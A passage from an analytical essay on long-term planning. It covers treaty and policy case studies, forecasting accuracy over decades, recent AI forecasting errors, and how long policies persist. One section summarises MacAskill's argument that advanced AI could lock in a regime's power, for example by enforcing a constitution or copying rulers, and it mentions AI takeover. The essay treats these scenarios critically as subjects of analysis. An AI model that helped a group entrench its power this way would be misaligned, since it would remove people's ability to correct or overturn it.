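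To estimate the treaty's effect, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone layer. This probably overstates what the treaty prevented, because some governments would have acted anyway. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the early cuts out of self-interest. Their argument is less convincing for the later worldwide phase-out, which included many countries that could not easily have afforded it alone.

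### Writing a broad goal into law

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is a much broader attempt. According to the Welsh parliament's web page on the Act, it aims to put sustainable development at the centre of public decisions and sets seven goals for the country's well-being, including a more equal Wales, a healthier Wales and a Wales with a thriving Welsh language. Councils, health boards and other public bodies must set objectives that contribute to the goals, and an independent commissioner advises them and reports on their progress.

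The Act has a better claim to public consent than most long-run plans. An elected parliament passed it after a 2014 national conversation called "The Wales We Want", which informed the law, according to The Good Lobby (2026). But people who want a healthier and more equal country can still disagree about how much tax to pay for it.

The official verdicts on Wales's Future Generations Act after ten years are mostly disappointing. Audit Wales, which examines public bodies' spending, found good examples of long-term thinking but also bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act was not driving the intended "system-wide change". In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term needs, that few members of the public knew about the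 Act, and that it lacked the power to hold anyone to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). The committee wants the next government to reform the law before the 2030 election.

Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who had scrutinised the original bill, blamed its vagueness. According to the Caerphilly Observer, he said it began as a sustainability bill, but nobody could define sustainability, so it became a bill about future generations, a term he thought might be just as vague. He warned that the Act could become a box-ticking exercise.

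Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, is more hopeful. In his *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), he calls the Act a pathway for positive change and asks politicians to publish a vision for the next 50 years alongside their promises for the next five. Supporters often cite the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner at the time had opposed. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, gave the cost as a reason and said he also attached great weight to the environmental damage. The Act may have strengthened the environmental case, but the cost might have been enough to cancel the road anyway.

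Conditions in Wales, like the UN's figures on the SDGs, are a poor guide to the policy's effect. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports rising anxiety, falling life satisfaction, and cuts to spending on preventing illness, but a pandemic and years of tight budgets in this period may have contributed to all three. The cuts are stronger evidence of the Act's effect than the anxiety is, because a law about long-term thinking should make public bodies protect spending on prevention.

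### Opponents who imagined the future together

In 1991 and 1992, while South Africans were negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, trade unionists, business people and academics met several times at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. Pieter le Roux, an economist, organised the project. Adam Kahane, who came from the oil company Shell, led the discussions. The participants did not negotiate or try to agree on an ideal society. They asked what might happen in the country over the next ten years, and settled on four stories:

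- In Ostrich, the white government refuses to face reality and no lasting settlement follows.
- In Lame Duck, a settlement produces a long transition under a government too weak to act.
- In Icarus, a popular new government spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes.
- In Flight of the Flamingos, the country makes sound policies and rises slowly, with everyone together.

Three of the scenarios are warnings, which fits the idea that people agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to pursue. The group published the scenarios in newspapers and presented them to political parties and companies.

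Icarus was the most striking story because left-wing participants helped to write a criticism of policies that many of their allies wanted. One participant, Trevor Manuel, became finance minister in 1996 and kept public borrowing under control. Another, Tito Mboweni, later ran the central bank. Admirers of Mont Fleur credit it with helping to steer the African National Congress (ANC) away from the spending boom that Icarus describes.

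This is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from the memories of participants and organisers. The ANC also had other reasons for caution. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, foreign investors were nervous, and South Africa took a loan from the International Monetary Fund in 1993. People who agreed to spend several weekends with their opponents may also have been readier to compromise from the start. The ANC's trade union allies fiercely opposed the 1996 economic policy, so the shared story did not produce lasting agreement on what to do.

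Kahane helped to run a similar exercise in Colombia in 1997, with guerrillas taking part by telephone. The war continued for almost two decades. President Juan Manuel Santos, who had taken part, praised the scenarios when his government was making peace. This could be a delayed success or a sign that such exercises have little effect until other conditions change. The evidence fits both readings because there was no comparison group in either country.

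### A transformation imposed from above

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, announced in 1967 that rural people should live together in villages and farm partly in common. Most lived in scattered homesteads at the time. Villages would make it easier to provide schools, clinics and clean water, and Nyerere hoped that shared work would prevent a class of rich landowners from forming. He insisted at first that nobody should be forced to join.

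By 1973 only about two million people, perhaps 15% of the population, lived in such villages. The ruling party then decided that everyone in the countryside must live in one by the end of 1976. Officials and soldiers moved families in lorries, and sometimes burned their houses to stop them from returning. At least five million people moved. Many ended up far from their fields or on poor soil, and communal farming mostly failed. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in the mid-1970s.

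The political scientist James Scott made this one of the main cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that the worst disasters of state planning combine four conditions: the state simplifies society so that officials can count and control it, its leaders have great faith in scientific planning (an outlook he calls high modernism), they are willing to use force, and the public is too weak to resist.

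Scott thought such plans fail because they ignore the practical knowledge of the people they affect. Tanzanian farmers knew which soils drained well and how far apart to plant in a dry year. Their scattered fields also protected them if rain failed in one place. Officials preferred straight rows of houses beside a road, which were easy to inspect. They could report how many people they had moved but had no figure for how well those people were farming. As Popper had warned, leaders who discourage criticism learn of their mistakes late.

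The same explanation covers the Soviet Union's forced collectivisation of farms, which began in 1929 and helped to cause a famine that killed more than five million people. Scott notes that collectivisation did give the state control over the grain supply. Whether the policy failed therefore depends partly on whose goals one uses to judge it. Scott attributes Tanzania's lower death toll partly to its weaker and less ruthless state.

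The economist Brad DeLong complained that Scott had largely repeated Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge without giving him enough credit. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil thought Scott paid too little attention to markets and companies, which also simplify the world and override local knowledge. Leander Schneider, who studies Tanzanian politics, argued in 2007 that high modernism explains villagisation poorly, because officials moved people in a rush, often with little of the careful planning the term suggests. On that view, too much planning was less of a problem than leaders who believed they knew best and answered to nobody.

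Drought, the rise in oil prices and the low prices the state paid farmers also hurt Tanzania in those years, so villagisation was not the only cause of the food shortage. It also met some of its aims. Far more children went to primary school by the end of the 1970s, and more people lived near a clinic. The government might have achieved much of this by building schools in places where people would move willingly.

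Scott's theory is more convincing about force than about simplification. Health workers in India searched for smallpox in more than 100 million homes, which required the kind of lists and maps that he distrusts. Their plan worked because it required little knowledge of how each village lived, and because missed cases soon became obvious. Scott accepted that states need to simplify, and his full argument applies only when all four of his conditions are present. But he chose his main cases because they failed, so they can't show how often similar plans succeed.

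### How the cases compare

| Case | Precision | Consent | Feedback | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDGs | Mostly numerical targets | Nearly all governments, but little public say | Regular statistics, with gaps in poor countries | None in law |
| SDGs | 169 targets, some vague | All governments at first, with later defections | Much better statistics | None in law |
| Smallpox | Zero cases | All governments, but some forced vaccination | Reports of new cases, which changed the method | Funding and pressure from the WHO |
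| Montreal Protocol | Dated limits on named chemicals | Two dozen countries, later all | Scientific reviews and air measurements | Trade restrictions and aid |
| Welsh Act | Seven broad goals | An elected parliament, after public discussion | Audits and the commissioner's reports | Mostly advice and publicity |
| Mont Fleur | Four stories, no targets | 22 volunteers | None built in | None |
| Villagisation | Everyone in villages by the end of 1976 | Voluntary, then forced | Counts of people moved, but little open criticism | State force |

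Precise targets helped in the two clearest successes, but villagisation had a precise target too. When a target is precise, people know what to do and others can see whether they have done it. If the target is bad, precision also speeds up the damage.

Feedback seems to matter more when someone can act on it. The smallpox campaign changed its method in response to it, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed their targets. Wales and the SDGs both have good reporting, but the people who receive the reports can do little to make anyone respond. Enforcement compels a response but is dangerous without consent. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on governments, but they could bargain over its terms. The Tanzanian state used force on farmers without giving them that chance.

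These comparisons are suggestive at best, because seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, especially when the goals differed so much in difficulty. Replacing a few chemicals is far easier than ending poverty, and easier to describe precisely. Precise goals may therefore succeed more often because they tend to be easier to achieve.

The cases are also famous, and people remember goals that ended in triumph or disaster. Suppose governments set 100 goals, 80 precise and 20 vague, and a fifth of each kind succeed. Of the 20 successes, 16 will be precise. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that precision helped, even though vague goals succeeded just as often.

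A fairer sample would include every attempt of a given kind. International campaigns have tried to eradicate seven diseases in humans: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. By the end of 2025 they had eradicated only smallpox. The campaigns against polio and Guinea worm had missed several deadlines, but cases of both had fallen by more than 99%.

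## How far ahead anyone can foresee or influence

Most of the plans that had deadlines were due within about 15 years. Anyone planning for a century needs to roughly foresee the effects of their actions, and needs those effects to last. Either is possible without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot prevent it. Columbus's voyages permanently changed two continents in ways he did not foresee.

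### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Researchers rarely test long-range forecasts because the results take so long to arrive. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists in the subject and others were well-educated generalists. They judged how likely various countries were to test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders.

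The error in the table is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over all three periods. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 24% |
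| Generalists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than the generalists and also gave higher probabilities to the countries that did go nuclear. The border specialists did no better than the generalists, but both groups did better than they would have by giving every border the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in 1997. Errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Presumably a weapons programme leaves more clues because it takes years and needs large facilities, whereas a border can move after a single war or coup.

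Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of being right, and they call the period placid. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in multiples of 10%, so people with more time might do better. Averaging many people's forecasts also reduced the error, especially in forecasts 25 years ahead.

Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to catastrophes. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave, on average, an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, while generalists gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. A single outcome cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. For the period to 2097, both groups put the chance at about 40%.

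Discussion does not reliably settle such questions either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists debate threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Neither group had changed the other's views much after four months, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

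### The trouble with scoring old forecasts

Governments and consultants have published thousands of long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and found it hard to learn much from their record. Many were too vague to check. One forecast from 1975 was that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, but it was unclear whether a single satellite or the whole network had to reach that speed.

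A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was about 3% too high. That is impressive, though many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

Few old forecasts came with probabilities, so it is hard to judge how well the forecasters did. Getting 60 forecasts out of 100 right is a good result if they claimed to be 60% sure of each one, but a bad result if they claimed to be 95% sure. Few reviewers compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that a trend will continue, so it is also unclear how much the forecasters' expertise added.

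The futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener made an easier list to assess in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge these forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving. The experts rated fewer than half of them as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications, where the underlying hardware had improved steadily for decades.

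Economists have had some success estimating how uncertain their long-range forecasts are. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West found that simple statistical models gave reasonably accurate ranges for some economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. But the ranges can be wide. If a variable drifts at random by about 2% a year, the typical drift after 25 years is 2% × √25 = 10%, and outcomes 20% away from the forecast would not be surprising. A pension fund can plan around such a range, but it would be little help in choosing between two constitutions.

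### What recent AI forecasts imply for deadlines

Forecasts about AI have recently gone wrong within two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by experts, superforecasters, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table lists some of the wrong predictions, including two of Todd's own.

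| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

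Todd says he made his early errors partly because he doubted that a recent acceleration would last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd's guess for the revenue of the leading companies now looks too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by this point. Forecasts for a single year also did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

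These errors are a problem for any plan tied to a date. Suppose that in early 2025 a government wanted safeguards in place before AI could solve famous open problems, and expected to need ten years to build them. Based on the researchers' median forecast, it would have planned to start in 2044, 18 years after AI solved such problems. Planners could instead start when AI passes an agreed test, but if safeguards take three years to build and the test gives only one year's warning, the safeguards will be two years late. Work on slow safeguards therefore has to begin before anyone knows when society will need them.

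Kahn and Wiener's list shows that moving every date forward would be just as wrong. Forecasts also need to separate when AI can do something from when society changes because of it, since people have recently been much better at predicting when society changes.

AI may improve foresight. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup forecasting contest for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest's questions were resolved within months. Among human forecasters, greater skill also extends foresight by months. A 2015 study found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as regular forecasters were about events 60 days away.

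Planners mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before the paper, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead planners about a policy's effects. If governments tend to adopt long-term plans when their economies are already growing, growth will follow the plans even if the plans don't cause it.

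### How long policies last

Charities that campaign for new laws have often assumed that a victory only brings a policy forward by about five years, because someone else would have won it soon anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this using more than 800 American state policies that had come within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing in referendums since 1900. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so any later difference between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should come mostly from the result itself.

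A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap already exceeded 40 percentage points after 20 years, so over 100 years a narrow win adds at least 0.4 × 100 = 40 years in force on average, eight times what the charities assumed. Most of the failed proposals that eventually became law did so in the first few decades.

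Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Inattention can help a sound policy last, but it can also keep a bad one in place regardless of what current voters want.

The results have limits as evidence about long-run plans. The effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, since these are more likely to pass eventually after failing once. In the US Congress, failed proposals often came back in a weaker form. A law can also stay in force long after it has stopped mattering. And the study covers states that kept the same basic form of government throughout.

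Some researchers have found effects that lasted much longer. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in the mines. The economist Melissa Dell compared places on either side of the forced-labour area's boundary in Peru and found in 2010 that household consumption was about 25% lower inside it. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2012 that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death. The link was weaker in cities with more trade or immigration.

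In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many results of this kind could be illusions. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another in wealth, religion and much else, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose 100 towns form ten clusters of ten, and the towns within each cluster are identical. There are only ten independent observations, so an analysis that counts 100 will understate its standard error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. An effect that seems to be four times its standard error is then only about 1.3 times as large, which could easily be due to chance.

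Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals on persistence, the lasting effect of historical causes on modern outcomes. In most of them, random numbers generated to be similar in neighbouring places often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did. This makes the large literature on persistence much less convincing than the number of positive results suggests, though it doesn't show that history leaves no traces.

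Even where the effects are real, they don't show that anyone can steer the distant future. The Spanish officials wanted silver and were not trying to influence household budgets in modern Peru.

### How AI could make influence last

Many people who care about the distant future think the effects of today's choices will fade, or "wash out", unless humanity goes extinct. MacAskill argues against this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for effects that history could easily have avoided, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

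He points out that extinction may be less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this region of space at about 50%. If each chance were 50%, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. People who want to prevent an AI takeover already judge one civilisation to be better than another, since the AI would probably build its own.

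In the past, rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and new inventions or foreign armies disrupted the existing order. MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove many of these sources of change. A dominant government could write a constitution and train an AI to enforce it. It could store copies of the AI in several places and use the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if they could verify what each other's AIs were built to do.

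Rulers could also live indefinitely, or leave behind AI copies of themselves. MacAskill imagines a Stalin whose officials, police and soldiers are all copies of him. People who can design the next generation could give it their own values, so a dictator might not need surveillance. Some people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

Disruption from outside could end as well. Once people have invented nearly everything possible, no new weapon will overturn the existing order. If defending a star system is far easier than attacking it, whoever gets there first may keep it. Sending small craft to every star system in the galaxy would take little energy compared with the Sun's output, so someone could claim them soon after very capable AI is developed.

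A regime does not need all these powers at the outset. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long the regime is likely to last depends on whether its risk of falling declines over time. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten of these doubling periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

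MacAskill thinks this could start soon because AI as capable as people will probably arrive soon. He cites a forecast on the site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of such AI by 2045. He expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, and many rulers in history have tried to entrench themselves when they could. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the long-run future.

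The recent pace of AI progress supports the part of his argument about timing, but the rest is much harder to check. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, but it gives no reason to think that society will settle like a wheel rather than keep changing like the weather. An AI that guards a constitution would also have to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined, and faithful copies of the AI could disagree about what the constitution requires.

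It is also easier to argue that an outcome would last than that trying to bring it about would predictably do good. Someone who is sure that one of two powers will dominate space forever still has to work out which would be better and whether their own efforts would help that one win.

### Whether we are clueless about distant effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any choice affects who is born later, so its unforeseeable effects may be far larger than its foreseeable ones. Lenman concluded that consequences cannot be the main guide to what we ought to do.

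A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one, so the bandit could ignore both possibilities. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for cases where nobody has any reason to expect the effects to lean one way, but she thought other cases were harder. Giving out bed nets to prevent malaria saves children, but it may also change population growth, politics and the environment. People have reasons to expect both good and bad effects from these changes and don't know how to weigh them.

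Suppose a policy will certainly save one million years of life soon, and will later either save or cost another 100 million. If p is the chance that the later effect is good, the expected total in millions of years is

1 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 99.

If p is exactly 50%, the distant effects cancel and the policy gains one million years. But the policy is worthwhile only if p is above 49.5%. If all we know is that p is between 45% and 55%, the estimate ranges from a loss of nine million years to a gain of 11 million.

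Greaves and MacAskill reply elsewhere that this is ordinary uncertainty, and that people should act on their best estimate. That works if evidence favours one estimate over another. But people fail to think of some effects at all. When engineers introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930, they could not have weighed the damage to the ozone layer, because nobody proposed how it might happen until 1974. They could have reserved some probability for surprises, but would have had no basis for judging whether those surprises would be good or bad.

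Another reply is to look for choices whose effects would be clearly good or bad for a very long time, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship. This is the most promising answer, because the reasons to think such a regime would be bad don't depend on a detailed forecast. But it applies to few of the choices planners face. Keeping options open doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because people in the future could still choose something terrible.

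Some plans still make sense even if Lenman's argument is right. People have good reasons to prevent malaria, for example, that don't depend on what happens in the year 3000. The argument is a much bigger problem for someone who accepts a definite loss now for the sake of a distant gain.

### Measures that need little foresight

Plans differ widely in how much their authors have to foresee.

| Measure | What planners have to foresee | What happens if they are wrong |
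|---|---|---|
| A rule that expires after ten years | What will be useful in the next decade | The rule lapses, or people renew it with changes |
| Monitoring for new diseases | That some dangerous disease will appear | They waste some money |
| A technical target for 2060 | How fast technology and costs will change | The target turns out to be trivial or impossible |
| A permanent division of space | Who will exist, what they will want and what space will be worth | The losers may never be able to change it |
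| A constitution enforced by AI | Which rules will suit conditions nobody has imagined | The AI may go on enforcing them |

Commitments that expire are useful because they end unless someone renews them, whereas the policies Freitas-Groff studied stayed in force when people stopped thinking about them. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

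An end date removes good laws as readily as bad ones. If a safeguard must be renewed every ten years and has a 90% chance each time, it has only a 39% chance of lasting a century. End dates therefore suit rules that planners are unsure about, or that would be dangerous if wrong, but make less sense for a ban on torture. A fixed term can also be too long when technology changes quickly, so a ten-year rule on AI would need a way to trigger an earlier review.

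An end date does not guarantee that a measure will end. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire after 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. People who gain from a temporary measure have time to organise to defend it. The danger is greatest when the measure gives them power over its renewal, as in MacAskill's example of a government that uses its first ten years to secure the next twenty.

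Space could pose this problem sooner than most people expect. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize resources within the solar system and gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Governments could agree to ban such claims for 20 years without knowing what the best permanent rules would be. But if they granted one country a 20-year licence to collect the energy, that country might be strong enough by the end to ignore the expiry date.
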